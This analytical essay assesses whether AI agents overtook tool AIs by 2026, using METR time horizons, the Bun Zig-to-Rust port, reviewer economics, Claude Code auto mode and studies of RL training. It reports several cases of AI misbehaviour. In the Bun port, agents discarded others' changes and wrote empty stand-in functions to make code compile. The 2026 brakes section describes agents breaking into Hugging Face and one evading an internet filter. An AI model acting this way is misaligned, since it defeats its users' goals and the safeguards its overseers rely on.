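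METR hires skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. A curve fitted to the results gives the chance of success as a function of the human time *t*:

```
log-odds of success = a − b × log(t)
50% horizon: log(t) = a / b
80% horizon: log(t) = (a − log 4) / b
```

Here *a* reflects how capable the agent is, and *b* reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because a higher success rate requires easier tasks.

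In the January 2026 release of its current task suite, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours".

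These horizons measure how difficult a task an agent can complete, though people often misread them as the time it can work unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of the results, rules out that reading. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

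The tasks are also more clearly defined than real work, with full instructions and a score that a computer can check. The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an experienced employee would often need much less time for the same job. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that long. Once a model solves nearly every task, the data hardly constrain the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks also tend to be guessed, not measured. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but by early March her January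 forecast, that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, felt much too conservative.

Outside statisticians have found further problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so part of the early rise in horizons took little improvement in ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons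 themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgment. AI designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

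OpenAI's own records suggest that agents' time horizons are shorter at work than on METR's chart. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that the benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do, and he thinks the gap is widening. He is right that readers shouldn't equate 16 hours on METR's chart with two days of an employee's work. But some of the gap may come from how human time is measured, since METR times newcomers and OpenAI's estimates presumably assume people who know the company's code.

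The exact number of hours matters less for the tool-versus-agent question than for forecasts of superintelligence. By any of these estimates, an agent in early 2023 could finish jobs of a few minutes, and an agent in late 2026 can often finish jobs of a few hours. An agent that fails after a few minutes has little practical use, and most people would rather have a tool that gives them advice.

### Eleven days of Bun

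In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and millions of people download it each month. Sumner had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and the resulting crashes and leaks worried him. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to port it, working on nothing else. He describes the port in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026). Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was an employee testing the company's own pre-release model, Claude Fable 5, and had reason to present the model favorably.

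He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. Over 11 days he ran about 50 "workflows", each a loop that worked through a list of jobs. For each job, one copy of Claude did the work, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, which made them less likely to accept faulty justifications. At the peak, about 64 copies were running at once.

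Two minutes into the full run, one copy of Claude ran a command that set aside everyone's unfinished changes, and another ran one that discarded them. Sumner changed the workflow to forbid such commands. Later, when he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. When he saw such faults, he changed the workflow and left the code to the agents.

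Once everything had been translated, the compiler found about 16,000 errors. Gergely recounts in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents worked through them from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, partly while Sumner and his team slept. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after it had passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms with no test skipped or deleted. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner has since counted 19 bugs that the port introduced, all of which have been fixed.

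This was an agent by Karnofsky's definition. In the busiest hour the agents recorded 695 changes, about one every five seconds, too fast for a person to approve each one. Sumner still decided whether to attempt the port and whether to merge it. Until he merged them, the million added lines were in effect a proposal. He read a good deal of the code and checked that the reviewers were doing their job, but he relied mostly on the tests, which make over a million checks. His role was like that of the human in Yudkowsky's theorem-prover example, who suggests the route and lets the machine follow it.

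Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, searched his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been fully released. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version to customers, though it doesn't show that the code is good. Gergely thought others could repeat the feat if they had an engineer who knew the code very well, a willingness to spend a lot without knowing the outcome, and an extremely thorough test suite, which few projects have.

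The port also does not prove a time horizon of a year. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel, and much of the port consisted of files that agents could translate that way. Untangling the dependencies between Bun's parts and fixing the last failing tests came closer to a single long task, but Sumner was watching and adjusting the loops during that work.

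### Scaffold or model?

Turner forecast in 2023 that most real-world agency would come from scaffolds, not from the model itself. By scaffolds he meant loops that make a model plan, criticise, execute and repeat. Sumner's workflows fit this description closely. The loop made the system criticise its own work, and the list of jobs kept it going when any one copy of Claude would have stopped after its own job.

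*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides similar evidence. It reports tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached 50% success only on questions that take people about three minutes. Subtracting this result from METR's would not measure the scaffold's contribution, because the benchmarks differ and because a model can write out its reasoning in a single reply without a scaffold. Still, the result suggests that a model's long-horizon ability depends heavily on being able to write things down and read them back.

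But most of the agency seems to have come from the models. If scaffolds had supplied most of it, a good scaffold should have made GPT-4 a good agent. Better scaffolds have raised scores, but the time horizons on METR's chart rose from minutes to hours as developers put newer models into broadly similar loops. METR left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of its latest estimates, partly because they would have needed significant changes to how the scaffold calls tools.

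The change in between came largely from training. Developers increasingly used reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check success, which, according to Newsroom America, drove the gains in coding and mathematics. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation, because developers can't keep multiplying that share. A model trained this way has practised choosing a command, reading the error and trying something else, and the scaffold only lets it use that skill.

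The Bun port makes the distinction between tool and agent even less clear, because Claude wrote and edited many of the workflows at Sumner's request. Claude also did things nobody had asked for, such as writing the empty stand-ins, which compiled but defeated the purpose.

Turner's forecast partly held up. Agency can mean having a goal and carrying on until it is met, and the prompt and the loop still supply much of that. It can also mean being able to choose sensible next steps and recover from mistakes, which now comes mostly from the model because developers trained it to do this.

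Tallinn's claim also partly held up. The added program stayed as trivial as he said, and the simplest version fits on an index card. But the failures of 2020 and 2023 show that the program was not enough to turn the predictors of the time into working agents, and the models that succeed with it today are no longer the pure predictors he had in mind. He could fairly reply that he meant a *powerful* predictor, which GPT-3 was not. Settling the point would require running METR's tasks on a recent base model, one with the latest pretraining but no training to act as an agent.

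## Did agents win out over tools in practice?

By 2026 agents could often finish jobs that take people a few hours, so users could choose between a system that advises and one that does the work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern had predicted that agents would "systematically be preferred over Tool AIs unless they're considerably worse". One of his reasons was that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver with good directions still has to drive, and a tip about a share price that will last a few microseconds is useless to a person, who can't read it in time.

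The word "unless" makes the claim hard to refute, because wherever people stick with tools, someone can reply that the agents there are still considerably worse. A fair test needs a field where agents are roughly as good as tools, and so far programming is the only such field with much data.

### How much does a reviewer slow things down?

Gwern's argument that human approval slows work down relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a job takes an hour. One person works on it for 40 minutes and a colleague reviews it for 20. If an AI system takes over the work and does it *s* times faster, but the colleague still reviews the result, then:

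```
new time = 20 + 40 / s
speed-up = 60 / (20 + 40 / s)
```

If a 60-minute job includes 20 minutes of review, an AI that does the rest twice as fast cuts the job to 40 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5. One that works ten times as fast cuts it to 24 minutes, a speed-up of 2.5. Even an infinitely fast AI leaves the 20 minutes of review, so the job can't be done more than three times faster.

The pressure to drop the reviewer grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes a person 40 minutes and the review takes another 20. Skipping the review would save a third of the time. If an AI is ten times faster, the work takes 4 minutes and the review still takes 20, so skipping the review makes the whole job six times faster.

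Gwern's example was high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions, and rivals without an overseer will beat the firm. He thought this explained the collapse of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012. No firm in that business could stay profitable with many people overseeing trades, so nobody could step in quickly when the program went wrong.

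### When does dropping the reviewer pay?

Speed is worth having only if the extra mistakes cost less than the review did. Take some invented figures. A successful job is worth 100, and a review costs 20, including the delay. The reviewer catches every error and puts it right, so a reviewed job always ends in success. An error that nobody catches costs 400. If the agent fails with probability *p*, then:

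```
with a reviewer:  100 - 20 = 80
agent alone:      100 × (1 - p) - 400 × p = 100 - 500p
agent wins if:    100 - 500p > 80, so p < 4%
```

In general, the agent is the better choice when its failure rate is below the cost of review divided by the value of a success plus the cost of a failure. If review costs 20, a success is worth 100 and a failure costs 400, the limit is 20/500, or 4%. If a failure costs only 20, the limit rises to 20/120, or about 17%. If delay doubles the cost of review in the first example, the limit rises to 8%.

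This quantifies "considerably worse". An agent that goes wrong even one time in twenty is too unreliable to run alone when failures have serious consequences, but people will tolerate far more frequent failures when the consequences are minor.

Mistakes in programming are relatively easy to undo because developers save their work in small, reversible steps called commits, and tests catch many mistakes before any customer sees them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is consistent with the explanation that agents are used most where mistakes are easy to fix. Claude classified 998,481 actions taken by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Software engineering made up nearly half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Counting single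 actions exaggerates the share of programming, which takes many small steps, and Anthropic could not check most of Claude's labels by hand.

Low-stakes mistakes are probably not the only reason agents came to coding first. The people who build agents are programmers, and they could train models on code more easily than on most other work.

### The human in the chess team

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer never makes things worse, and Gwern thought chess showed that one can. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with a few ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. For years afterwards, people cited that result as proof that a person and a computer together beat either alone.

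According to Gwern, the partnership between chess players and computers was already changing. At first, grandmasters chose the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later players, many of them not grandmasters, let several programs suggest moves and picked among them. From about 2007, he wrote, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People then limited themselves to preparing opening moves for their programs.

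The direction he described looks right, though the date is hard to confirm because large tournaments of this kind became rare. The best surviving test is correspondence chess, whose official rules let players consult computers for days over a move. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws, which suggests that the person adds very little. The draws don't show that the person does harm, since players with days to think rarely enter the wrong move by mistake. And if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, no human partner could improve on that result.

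Chess is also an easy case for Gwern's argument because the program's definition of winning is exactly the same as the player's. In the Bun port, by contrast, a person had to notice that Claude's empty stand-in functions were not what he wanted.

### Do people still approve each step?

Claude Code provides the best evidence on whether people keep approving an agent's actions, although nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default, so anyone who wanted it to act without asking had to change the setting.

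Many users let agents act without approving each step. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but by this point one instruction typically set off about ten actions, and people can only interrupt actions they notice.

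Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. People who still saw the prompts approved 97% of them.

Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

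If reviewers caught ordinary mistakes at that rate, the agent alone would be the better choice at failure rates up to about 29%, instead of 4%, in the example with expensive failures. In the example with cheap failures, review would never be worthwhile.

But the experiment probably makes people look more careless than they are at work. The testers were using a practice environment, not their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "yes". Claude Code's users also pay attention when a decision seems to matter. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, they rejected 39% of them.

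Anthropic responded by starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode" from 14 August. This mode sends each action to an automated checker instead of asking the user to approve it. The checker blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and allows the rest. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, and if the checker cost nothing to run, an agent using it would beat even a perfect human reviewer in the expensive example, as long as the agent failed less than about 36% of the time.

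By Karnofsky's definition, the default setting had changed from roughly a tool to an agent. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. The company says that people who use auto mode in its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for inclusion in a project). It also says, in *Running auto mode in production*, that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison, and keener users may have switched first. The usage figures from before August are better evidence of what people prefer, because afterwards many users got an agent without asking for one.

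People who used agents kept some of the decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions with Claude between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. These percentages are rough because a model judged who made the decisions.

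### What happened to code review

A programmer who lets an agent run for an hour can still have someone read the result. Colleagues usually review a pull request before merging it into the main code. One review at the end takes much less work than a hundred approvals along the way, so people seem most likely to stay in the loop at this stage.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized customer-support software company as it tried to keep this step. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer aimed to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used records for 802 developers over 28 months, 564 of whom had enough data for the estimates. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the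 same.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. However, the study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and two other methods gave smaller effects that were at best barely statistically significant. The firm also set no limit on its AI budget, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

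By the end, the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

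As Amdahl's law predicts, human review became the bottleneck. Late in the study, the managers began sending some code through AI review and automatic approval because they had more than their reviewers could read, not because they had decided human review was worthless. Gwern had described the same drift in the American drone programme, which grew faster than the air force could find pilots to oversee it, turning the pilots it had into "rubberstamps".

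Quality did not obviously suffer. The firm did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and authors did not follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. The AI reviewers may have done the job well, or human reviewers may never have caught much. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Other data suggest that the firm was not unusual but that the decline is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, almost the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very busy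 people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so 61% is an upper limit on the share accepted unread. Most reviewers who answered the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI had increased the number of pull requests they faced, including low-effort ones from newcomers.

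### More code, fewer extra releases

If agents are much faster, their users should be finishing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts most public code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

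Their study comes close to a direct comparison of tools and agents because it separates three generations of coding products. Autocomplete, which is plainly a tool, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works alongside them. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return it when it is finished. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

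The gains shrank at each later stage of production. With all three generations together (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents), developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, meaning finished versions that users can install. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10% and interactive agents by about 20%, which accounts for the 30%, so autonomous agents seem to have added almost nothing at that stage.

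The researchers attribute this to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. At that value, even unlimited free code would raise the number of releases by only a limited amount, as in Amdahl's law. They also found more new apps in most of the four app stores they examined, but no increase in how much people used a new app in its first three months.

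These results support Gwern's mechanism. People are the slow step, which gives firms a reason to automate review and release as well as coding. But so far, an agent that writes code unsupervised has been worth much less to its owner than its number of commits suggests. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

Many developers do not want to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that its new productivity experiment had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. An experiment from early 2025 had found experienced open-source developers 19% slower with AI, but METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did then. The refusals don't show how many developers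 wanted AI to act without approval.

### Outside programming

Tools are still ahead in the rest of the economy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Some 47% said their organisation was rolling out chatbots across the company, while about two in ten said the same of agents. Agents are catching up in large firms. Among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller firms stayed at 22%.

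The survey answers are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The answers also don't show whether agents replaced chatbots, because a company that buys agents can keep its chatbots. The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, so the survey doesn't yet show that the spread of agents has affected company profits.

A fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. That is far less than an engineer's salary but much more than most office software costs.

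Failure also has much more serious consequences in some kinds of work, and the law often adds to them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it, whatever wrote it, so a careful lawyer has to read what the AI produces. Airlines still fly with two pilots because regulators require them, even though autopilots do most of the flying. Gwern doubted that human pilots make flights safer on balance, since human error now causes most accidents. But that statistic leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent.

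Law can also enable the use of agents. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, where regulators allow it and the company is responsible for accidents. Gwern said people wanted Google Maps to get them to their destination without having to drive, and these taxis do that.

Even in programming, the vendors leave some decisions to people. Anthropic at first kept its largest corporate customers on the old setting so their administrators could review the new one, and it still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

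### The brakes of 2026

Gwern had allowed that forces such as law and the fear of disasters could slow the move to agents. The clearest examples of such fear slowing work came from OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, a step it announced on 18 August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

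In September, an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Read literally, this went beyond the pause in training that news reports described. It meant OpenAI was turning its best agents back into tools until it trusted its safeguards, since a model that may not use tools can only answer. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

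These decisions fit the break-even calculation. A break-in at another company does far more damage than a broken build, so a developer that expects more break-ins should demand a much lower failure rate before letting an agent run alone. The pauses are also evidence against the idea that competition always wins in the short run, since OpenAI gave up time and a product while its rivals kept working.

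They did not reverse the trend among users, though. Anthropic made auto mode the default four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, and extended it in October, after the September pause.

Gwern's economic claim held up. Where agents became good enough, people chose to drop approval steps, and at least one firm let human review shrink because reviewers could not keep pace. Tallinn's prediction that rivals would try to cut the time their systems spend waiting for people also held up. Almost all the evidence comes from one industry, and much of it from one company that profits from the result. Chatbots still lead in other industries, but that would count against Gwern only if agents there were already about as good as chatbots, and nobody has shown that they are.

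## Did the ability to act make AI systems more intelligent?

Gwern's economic claim could hold even if agents were no more intelligent than tools, because removing the person saves time. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he also predicted that agents would be better at inference and learning, so even someone who only wanted good answers should prefer an agent. He expected the best tool to be at most as intelligent as the best agent, "probably worse, and possibly much worse".

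One of Gwern's reasons is that a learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a hidden boundary lies between 0 and 1, and each example reveals whether one point falls above or below it. A learner that receives random examples needs about 1,000 to place the boundary to within a thousandth. A learner that chooses its examples needs only 10, because it can test the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, and ten halvings shrink the interval to 1/1,024. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε). Gwern cites smaller gains, of 50% or more, for real experiments.

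He counted many things as actions: which parts of an input a network focuses on, how long it keeps computing, which examples it learns from, and what it does in the world. The first, called attention, is now central to every leading language model. If attention counts as acting, no strong system is a pure tool and the claim cannot be proved wrong. A fairer test is whether systems get better at answering questions when they can try things and learn from the results.

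### The superset proof

Gwern offered a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so agents can do everything tools can do. When acting helps, an agent can do better.

The logic is sound, but it concerns the best possible agent, and people have to use the agents that developers manage to train. Call the distance between a trained system and the best of its kind its shortfall. Then:

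```
best agent ≥ best tool
trained system = best of its kind - shortfall
the trained agent wins if:
    best agent - best tool > agent's shortfall - tool's shortfall
```

Extra options tend to increase the shortfall because the system has more to learn. An agent that can search the web has to learn which pages to trust and which questions it answers better from memory.

Gwern stated two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where acting is useless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. He also acknowledged that someone could accept the proof and still think tool AIs and agent AIs are equally intelligent.

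An untrained agent may need impossibly many tries to learn by exploring. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with ten options, only one of them right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10²⁰ tries, so in practice it never earns a reward and never learns. Gwern argued that a tool could learn little from data on a robot arm moving at random, because the arm would almost never grip anything. An agent that starts out moving its arm at random has the same problem. Gwern acknowledged this for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where simple exploration finds almost no rewards, and he called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

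### What passive prediction achieved

The most general systems of the early 2020s avoided this problem by learning nearly everything from text in pretraining, when a model runs no experiments and chooses none of its data. GPT-3 learned to translate, summarise and write simple programs this way. GPT-4 then passed professional exams, and OpenAI found that the base model did about as well on multiple-choice exams as the finished one. Training from human feedback had made GPT-4 easier to use but not noticeably better at these exams.

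Gwern wrote that a tool only gives its best guess from a fixed dataset, and that gathering more data "probably won't help that much". Developers then trained much larger models on far more text, and the enormous gains are some of the strongest evidence against his claim.

Some people who had followed the debate were surprised by how general language models were. Addison said so in the 2023 thread that West started, and even Habryka, who disagreed with him about how agentic the models were, saw "a surprising amount of generality" in them. Drexler, looking back at his own report that year, concluded that systems can learn "without striving and acting". He had argued in 2019 that people confuse learning with competence. Language models show the difference, since they can learn about chemistry without ever attempting a reaction.

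Gwern replies that learning by imitation is itself a form of reinforcement learning from recorded data. The people who wrote the text were agents, and a programming forum is full of their attempts, error messages and fixes. A model trained on it learns from other people's actions. This helps explain why pretraining worked so well, but it does not support Gwern's prediction that the learner's own agency would make the difference, because these models had none.

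### What practice with rewards added

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems (a table in the same post gives 9%), and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. When OpenAI drew 1,000 answers per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%.

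The gains varied widely by subject. On graduate-level science questions, o1's score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge across 57 subjects, the score rose from 88% to 90.8%. Practice seems to have helped more with questions that take many steps of working than with those that depend on knowing facts. OpenAI did not say whether the two models had the same pretraining, so other changes may account for part of the gain.

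By Karnofsky's definition, o1 was still a tool because it only returned text. But it fits Gwern's account of learning quite well. Gwern had described treating a system's outputs as actions that may earn a reward, and o1 improved by trying lines of reasoning and keeping those that worked.

Pretraining made this kind of practice feasible. In the 20-step task above, a model pretrained well enough to choose correctly 70% of the time at each step succeeds about once in 1,250 tries (0.7²⁰), and one that is right 90% of the time about once in eight. Either can learn from its successes. Gwern's own example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, was trained in the same order. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

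### New ability, or ability that was already there?

A dispute began in 2025 over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries.

In an invented example, a model solves each of two problems on 2% of tries before training. After training, it solves the first on 60% of tries and never solves the second.

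| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one try | 2% | 30% |
| Average success within 256 tries | 99% | 50% |

A user who asks once would much prefer the trained model, although it has lost the ability to solve one of the problems.

In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models caught up and passed them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained counterpart. Lucky guesses did not explain the base model's success. The researchers read its answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the training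 had made the model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

This distinction makes little practical difference to most users, because someone who can't check answers gains nothing from one correct answer among 255 wrong ones. But it matters for Gwern's claim. If training with rewards only selects among abilities the model gained in pretraining, then the model learned those abilities through passive prediction.

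One explanation for the result is that standard training has nothing to work with on problems the model never solves. The usual method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares them:

```
credit for an answer = (its reward - the group's average) / spread of the rewards
```

If every answer fails, all the rewards and their average are 0, so every answer gets zero credit. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the problem, which is a small-scale case of Gwern's condition about exploration.

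Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got round this with partial credit. They rewrote Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots, in a program syntax that no model could have seen before. A small model, Qwen3-4B, failed every test puzzle of one type in 128 tries, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help. The researchers then rewarded it for each test case that a program passed, and later switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. It solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, then improved sharply and ended up solving all of them. That looks like a new skill, at least by Yue and colleagues' own measure. In a separate set of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations, but kept failing when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

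Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead used worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries, showed it the solutions, and resumed training with rewards. Success within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while standard training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the 9.8-point gain must have come from the teacher's solutions.

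Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to combine skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used biographies of invented people, so that no model could know the facts in advance. To answer a question, a model had to combine a fact it had memorised with one in the text it was given. A model trained on worked examples of this task scored 90% on familiar kinds of question and 18% on questions involving unfamiliar relations. Reinforcement learning closed much of that gap, but only if the model had first learned the two skills separately.

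*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on chains of three functions and tested them on chains of up to eight. Training with rewards added little on combinations the models had already seen, but about 40 points on average on the longer chains. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found similar transfer in an arithmetic game and reports that the pass@k metric can fail to detect it.

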